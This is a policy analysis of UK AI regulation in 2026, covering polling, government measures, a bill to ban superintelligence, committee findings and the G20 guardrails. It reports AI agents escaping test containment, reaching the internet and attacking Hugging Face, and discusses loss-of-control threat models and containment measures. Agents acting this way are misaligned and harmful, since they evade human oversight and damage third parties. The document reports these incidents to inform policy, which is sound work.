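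If managers investigated each case properly, the innocent workers might face nothing worse than an unpleasant interview. If managers just approved the software's list, 198 people could face punishment for nothing, and the managers could not explain why. This is passive loss of control on a small scale. The managers can still switch the software off, but they have stopped exercising judgement. The reply is right about this case, but the habits that let it happen, such as trusting a system nobody has checked and leaving no one responsible for its mistakes, would be far more dangerous if the system ran a power grid.

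The case for a shared cause is weaker for active loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because of faults in their training, their tasks and the network around them. A worker's right to an explanation and an appeal would not have stopped them, and better isolation of test environments would not help a worker wrongly accused by ordinary office software. AISI tests the most capable models, so it would never examine the much simpler model that an employer's software may use.

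Some remedies would help with both everyday harms and extreme risks. A law that stopped developers from passing on all their liability would give them a reason to test products for bias and for dangerous behaviour. A duty to report serious incidents could cover widespread wrongful accusations as well as an AI agent that escaped human control, if the law defined both as incidents. But a government could pass a strong law on frontier models and still leave the accused workers without redress, so ministers who accept the reply would have to show that their measures protected those workers.

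### What the British public thinks

Surveys find widespread concern about both kinds of harm, though the best-known ones predate the incidents of 2026. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. The poll found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 60% supported banning the development of AI that is smarter than people.

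Answers to the first question probably overstate the demand for strict rules, because the question mentions safety but no drawbacks. Few products of any kind are provably safe, and some supporters might change their minds if the law delayed a medical tool or made their favourite chatbot more expensive. The second question describes a ban more plainly, but people may have understood "smarter than people" in very different ways.

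In a survey published in March 2025 as *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK residents how often they had come across harms involving AI, such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes. Two-thirds (67%) said they had encountered at least one of these harms a few times or more. False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by fraud and deepfakes, at 58% each. These figures measure what people believed they had seen, and many could not have known for certain whether a scam or a false story involved AI.

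In the same survey, 88% of people said it was important that the government or regulators, and not only companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. People with quite different worries could agree with this, because "serious harm" could mean a biased benefits system or a runaway AI agent. Neither survey covered which harms people thought the government should tackle first, or how much disruption to everyday services they would accept in return for more safety.

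## What the UK is doing, and what MPs and ministers disagree about

Most people in Britain want the government or regulators to be able to stop a dangerous AI product, but nobody in government has a general power to halt a frontier model. Ministers rely mainly on voluntary testing, advice, spending and diplomacy. Many MPs, including two Labour select committee chairs, think this is too little. These MPs disagree about whether Parliament should regulate the most capable models or ban attempts to build anything much more powerful.

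### The government's measures and their legal force

Narayan set out some of the current measures in September, after the summer's incidents, and the Prime Minister's Office added others on 30 November. The Crime and Policing Act is the only item in the table that is already law. Ministers had not used its AI powers by mid-October, according to Rough.

| Measure | Risk it addresses | What it does | Legal force |
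|---|---|---|---|
| AISI testing | Both | Examines models before and after release | None, because companies take part voluntarily |
| AI biosecurity programme | Mainly misuse | Funds work on biological risks from AI | None |
| Agent incident response team | Both | Responds after an AI agent causes an incident | None |
| NCSC guidance on agents | Both | Advises organisations on running agents securely | None |
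| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Mainly misuse | Toughens security rules for essential services | Binding if Parliament passes it |
| National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | Mainly misuse | Aims to improve the defences of businesses and the public | None by itself |
| AI Cabinet committee | Both | Brings ministers together under Burnham | None |
| Four guardrails and the "Manchester Compact" | Both | Seeks agreement among G20 countries | None, and G20 agreements are normally political promises |
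| Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Mainly misuse | Lets ministers make AI safety rules, particularly on illegal AI-generated content | Law, but unused by October |

The biosecurity programme and the incident response team share £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan. The government has set aside £210 million for the cyber security of public services, and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. The Budget's £500 million for AI testing and cyber defences is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. These announcements may overlap, so adding them up could overstate the total. Most of the money appears to be for protecting computers, which helps against both criminals and AI agents that are out of control. Less of it would help prevent a loss of control, since the response team would start work only after an agent had gone wrong.

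The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the measure most likely to create new legal duties soon. It would tighten the rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But it does not yet cover government services such as the DWP's. After the attack on the DWP, the government promised an amendment, which would only commit the government to reviewing whether the rules should cover such services. As the government describes it, the Bill puts duties on organisations that might be attacked, so a developer whose AI agents had carried out an attack would not have to report it.

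The NCSC's guidance could gain some force later. Narayan said ministers would consider adding protections for autonomous AI to the Cyber Assessment Framework, which organisations use to check their own security, or to a statutory code of practice. Either change would mainly affect British organisations that use agents, such as hospitals, and would have little effect on a developer testing agents in California.

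### How the National Risk Register treats AI

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office, did not say whether it would. He replied that officials kept every risk under review, that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the government's Chronic Risks Analysis also covered it. He added that the science department's AI risk register included loss of control.

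Calling AI a chronic risk makes sense for passive loss of control, which builds up slowly, but it fits active loss of control badly, because that can happen quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so within days, and emergency planners would need to treat a larger attack of that kind as an acute emergency, like a flood or a power cut.

If the register listed loss of control as an acute risk, a department would have to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, and hospitals, councils and power companies could plan for it. The likelihood score would be little better than a guess, but much of the planning would not depend on it. For example, a hospital that had prepared to lose a widely used AI model for two weeks, while many organisations disconnected their networks, would also be better prepared for a criminal attack or another American export ban.

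The science department's register can't do this job unless the people who run essential services can read it, and Jarvis did not say whether they could. A different department may now run the register, because Burnham's government has since reorganised the departments responsible for AI.

### Regulating AI where people use it

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that year made a similar commitment, but no such law has followed. The government has mostly left AI to existing regulators, which oversee how it is used in their sectors. For example, the medicines regulator can check software that reads scans, and the financial regulator can check software that approves loans.

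There are good reasons to leave AI to specialist regulators. An invented fact is more dangerous in a prescription than in a pub quiz, and a specialist regulator is more likely to know which errors matter. A small firm that uses a model to write adverts also avoids having to apply for an AI licence. Ministers want to protect growth too. In February, a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate where necessary, but "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of AISI, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

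The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a gap in this approach. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they were not serving patients, borrowers or other customers whom a specialist regulator might protect. A British company running the same test would probably not have had to show any regulator that it could contain the agents.

On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan in a House of Commons letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In a statement to Parliament three days later, he announced spending, guidance and a possible code of practice, but no law aimed at frontier developers. Later that month, Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a letter that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was exploring narrower measures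 against national security risks.

*Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a broader proposal from the Joint Committee on Human Rights for an oversight body "with teeth" that would regulate the whole AI supply chain. Such a body could trace a fault from the employer who used a biased system back to the developer who trained it. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, so at least one leading campaigner against that more distant danger is also working on present harms.

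### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

At the Labour Party conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to Breese, he argued that Britain does not have the energy or data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. Narayan therefore refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

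Breese's article quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, telling the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can lawfully train a model on material they own or have a licence to use. If they copy work without permission, its owners may sue them, but a criminal prosecution is unlikely. Copyright therefore makes training a frontier model in Britain expensive and legally risky, regardless of how dangerous the model is, but doesn't forbid it to a developer with enough licences.

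Gregor Schmid, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, pointed to the case in which British courts have come closest to testing the question. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, partly for copying its pictures to train the generator. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain, and it dropped that claim. A developer can avoid the rule Narayan relies on by training its model abroad.

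Narayan's point about infrastructure is stronger as a description of Britain today, but the government is trying to expand that infrastructure. In July he told MPs that he had negotiated for 100,000 specialised AI chips and that the government's AI growth zones had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. He also said that Britain was not trying to spend heavily on a frontier language model (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). So he is probably right that nobody is about to build superintelligence in Britain. But a shortage of equipment does not legally prevent anyone from trying, and it does not protect Britain from a system built abroad.

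### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that nobody would control a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. On that view, Britain loses nothing by giving up the attempt to build one, although a ban would also deny it the benefits of such systems if developers learned to control them.

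ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm a system could do, rather than by how clever it is. The draft covers any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A narrow system for hacking government networks might therefore be illegal, while a system that outperformed every mathematician would be legal if it had no such power. This definition suits a law against loss of control, but developers would find it hard to apply because no existing test shows whether a model could make a police force ineffective.

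The draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors. The Home Secretary would monitor who uses large amounts of computing power, and would set precautions against improving four skills in AI systems: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Deliberately automating AI research would be a crime in itself, with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence. An individual could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

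These restrictions would affect some useful work. A British security firm might be committing an offence if it trained an AI system to break into its clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals did, because the training would improve the system's hacking skill. The ban on automated research may have a loophole. It applies only to AI systems that act with "material autonomy", which excludes any system whose aims and methods a person has approved before each important stage. A company could therefore comply by paying someone to approve plans they did not understand, which would replace the risk of active loss of control with the risk of passive loss of control.

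The draft is stronger on emergencies. It would let ministers order a developer to suspend an activity for up to six months at a time, whether or not the developer had broken the law. Ministers would also have to write plans for the arrival of superintelligence, including how to keep essential services running, and rehearse them every six months. The government could do that planning without passing the ban.

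In a letter dated 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, the Labour MP John McDonnell and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

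The bill's second reading, at which MPs normally debate a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. They probably did not debate it that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate on 19 November, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake also wanted limits on what he called runaway machine intelligence and binding rules for the most powerful systems. The bill is not law, and a backbencher's bill very rarely becomes law without government support.

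### The business committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members come from three parties, published its report the day before Lake's debate. It found ten gaps in British law and policy and recommended ways to close each one.

Four gaps arise before a model reaches the public. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. AISI has no legal right to test a model, and developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. Controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally are also inadequate.

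Another three gaps leave public bodies unable to check a model or act against it. No one is required to verify a company's safety claims independently, companies don't have to report incidents, and the government can't restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also found too little protection against the irreversible release of model weights, too few ways for victims to get redress, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

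The power to halt a model would matter most if AISI thought the model was dangerous and its developer disagreed. At present the developer decides. The committee argues that elected ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. But an official could not use the power consistently until someone had defined an unacceptable risk, so the definition needs to come first.

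The government would also have to decide who held the power. AISI has the expertise but is not a regulator, and companies might share less with it if it could block their products. A separate regulator could decide using AISI's evidence, but it would take time to set up. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says a frontier AI regulator may eventually be needed. It describes a debate about whether to create one soon or wait for better safety standards, perhaps giving ministers interim powers. Ministers could act quickly, but they would be more exposed than a regulator to pressure from companies and Washington.

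The committee recommends combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention, because it does not think one law would be enough. Hacking is already a crime, so new penalties would add most where existing offences do not cover the misuse. Pinsent Masons also cites findings by an expert group, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, that existing English law could make professionals liable for harm if they use AI without reasonable care, and some manufacturers liable whether or not they were at fault.

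### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, based on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

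The first is about loss of control and the fourth is largely about misuse. Openness and outside checks help with both. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Such an expert at OpenAI in June might have questioned the decision to let the hacking tests continue.

The fourth guardrail may be difficult for Burnham's own government. He told MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". In July, Narayan had praised open-source software because a child in his constituency could build things with it on a cheap computer, and said he wanted the same for AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including bad actors, so the government can't fully achieve both aims. It could support open release of weaker models and restrict the most capable ones, but it would then need to define which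 models to restrict.

Ministers want to reach international agreement before passing dedicated British legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes sense because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The main drawback is that negotiations could outlast the period when rules would be most useful. Britain would also be asking other countries for commitments that its own law does not impose on anyone. A British law, even one that applied to few companies, would give negotiators a tested text to copy.

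Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a better forum than a meeting of Britain's allies. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text or block it. The first guardrail is probably the easiest to agree on, since both governments have already spoken in favour of human control, but it is also the hardest to check.

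AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. If the standards specify exactly what a developer must measure and report, governments could use them even if the wider negotiations stalled. AISI relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so it may find it awkward to write strict standards for them.

### The companies' views and the fear of lost growth

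Burnham said that people in the AI industry, including at Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed and that they were worried about the pace of development. AI companies have a commercial reason to want common rules, because a company that slows down does not fall behind if its rivals have to slow down too. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones.

When Byrne asked whether the leading companies would follow the four principles, Burnham answered by describing these conversations. A company's general support for intervention is weak evidence that it would accept a rule delaying its next launch. On 13 October, Byrne's committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science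 and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

In 2024, a Lords committee warned that too much caution could make Britain miss an AI "goldrush", as IT Pro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports. The committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and that nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks, deserved more attention. The autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks supports its concern about cyber security. But the summer's incidents make loss of control harder to dismiss, although none of them threatened human existence.

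Byrne's committee uses growth as an argument for regulation, saying that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It cites estimates that AI could raise Britain's annual output by up to £38 billion each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The estimates cover the possible value of adoption, but not whether regulation would increase trust, or by how much.

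The same figures give a rough estimate of what delay might cost. Suppose a safety test held up every new model by two weeks. If the economy gained £38 billion of extra output a year, and all of it depended on having the newest models, the delay would make annual output about £1.5 billion lower, which is less than half of one per cent of the £400 billion gain. The true cost would probably be smaller, since people could go on using the previous model. The cost would be much larger if companies stopped offering their best models in Britain, so rules that drive companies away are a greater danger to growth than testing itself.

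### Would any of this have changed the events of 2026?

The table shows whether each of the main proposals would have changed any of the year's incidents, and whether Britain could enforce it against a developer based abroad.

| Proposal | Would it have changed a 2026 incident? | Could Britain enforce it against a foreign developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not the summer's incidents, and not the DWP attack unless it covered departments | Mostly no, since it applies to services in Britain |
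| Regulating AI where people use it | Unlikely, because most cases arose in testing | For products used in Britain |
| Existing copyright law | No | Only if training happens in Britain |
| Sobel's ban | Probably not | Only for work done in Britain |
| AISI's legal right to test models | Doubtful | As a condition of sale in Britain |
| Rules on containing models in tests | Yes, in most cases | Only at sites in Britain |
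| Compulsory incident reporting | Possibly Hugging Face, and earlier warning for Australia | As a condition of sale, if officials could detect silence |
| Power to halt a model | Only if officials had known about the early warnings | For sales in Britain, but not for tests abroad |
| Four guardrails | Yes, if developers had followed them | Only with other governments' help |

Containment rules would have made the most difference. A requirement to check that test environments were sealed would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. It might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which used an unknown flaw. But a rule that testing must stop after an escape might have stopped them, since OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet in May.

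Compulsory reporting could have helped in the same case if it covered near misses. If OpenAI had reported the May escape, a regulator would have had about two months to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face. A law that covered only serious harm would have produced a report only after the attack. A 24-hour deadline, counted from when OpenAI learned of the breach, would have given Australia an earlier warning only if the company had known well before it told the government.

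More testing by AISI would probably not have prevented the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests, including one of AISI's own. A ban on superintelligence would not have covered these agents unless a court read its definition very broadly. Sobel's bill is meant to prevent a later and much larger danger, so this is not a decisive objection to it, but its supporters can't cite the incidents as proof that it would work.

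Investigators have not said publicly how the attackers got into the DWP, so it is unclear whether any of these proposals would have stopped them. If the attackers used an open-weight model, a power to halt new releases would have come too late. Burnham has asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, which could find similar weaknesses whatever tools the attackers used.

### Enforcing British rules abroad

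Britain's main power over a foreign developer is its ability to restrict sales to British customers. For example, a company that earns £2 billion a year in Britain would lose at most about £77 million in sales there if it had to wait two weeks for AISI to test a new model. It would probably accept that to stay in the market. It would be more likely to leave if a British rule forced it to change its training worldwide at a cost of £5 billion. So Britain could realistically demand testing, reports and evidence of safety, but would struggle to dictate how a foreign company builds its models.

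Even a modest demand, such as access to new models for AISI, could fail if the company's own government objected. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before American tests. If British law had required that access, the companies could have obeyed both governments only by delaying their launches in Britain.

Sales restrictions are much less effective against open-weight models, since British users could download them from abroad. The business committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models. Britain could still regulate the companies that host them on British servers, or the hospitals and banks that use them.

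Britain has more direct power over work done on its own territory. Under ControlAI's draft, an offence requires a substantial part of the work to take place in Britain. That would cover research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but a company could move the work overseas. Britain would then lose jobs, and the move might not make anyone safer. Whistleblower protection would be less likely to drive research away, and a British employee who reported a dangerous test could help officials learn what was happening inside a foreign company.

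The government can also apply the strictest rules to AISI without waiting for foreign companies or a G20 agreement. AISI has already tightened its controls on internet access, and ministers could require independent checks of its test environments. If AISI showed that it could test dangerous abilities under such rules, companies would find it harder to argue that they were impractical.
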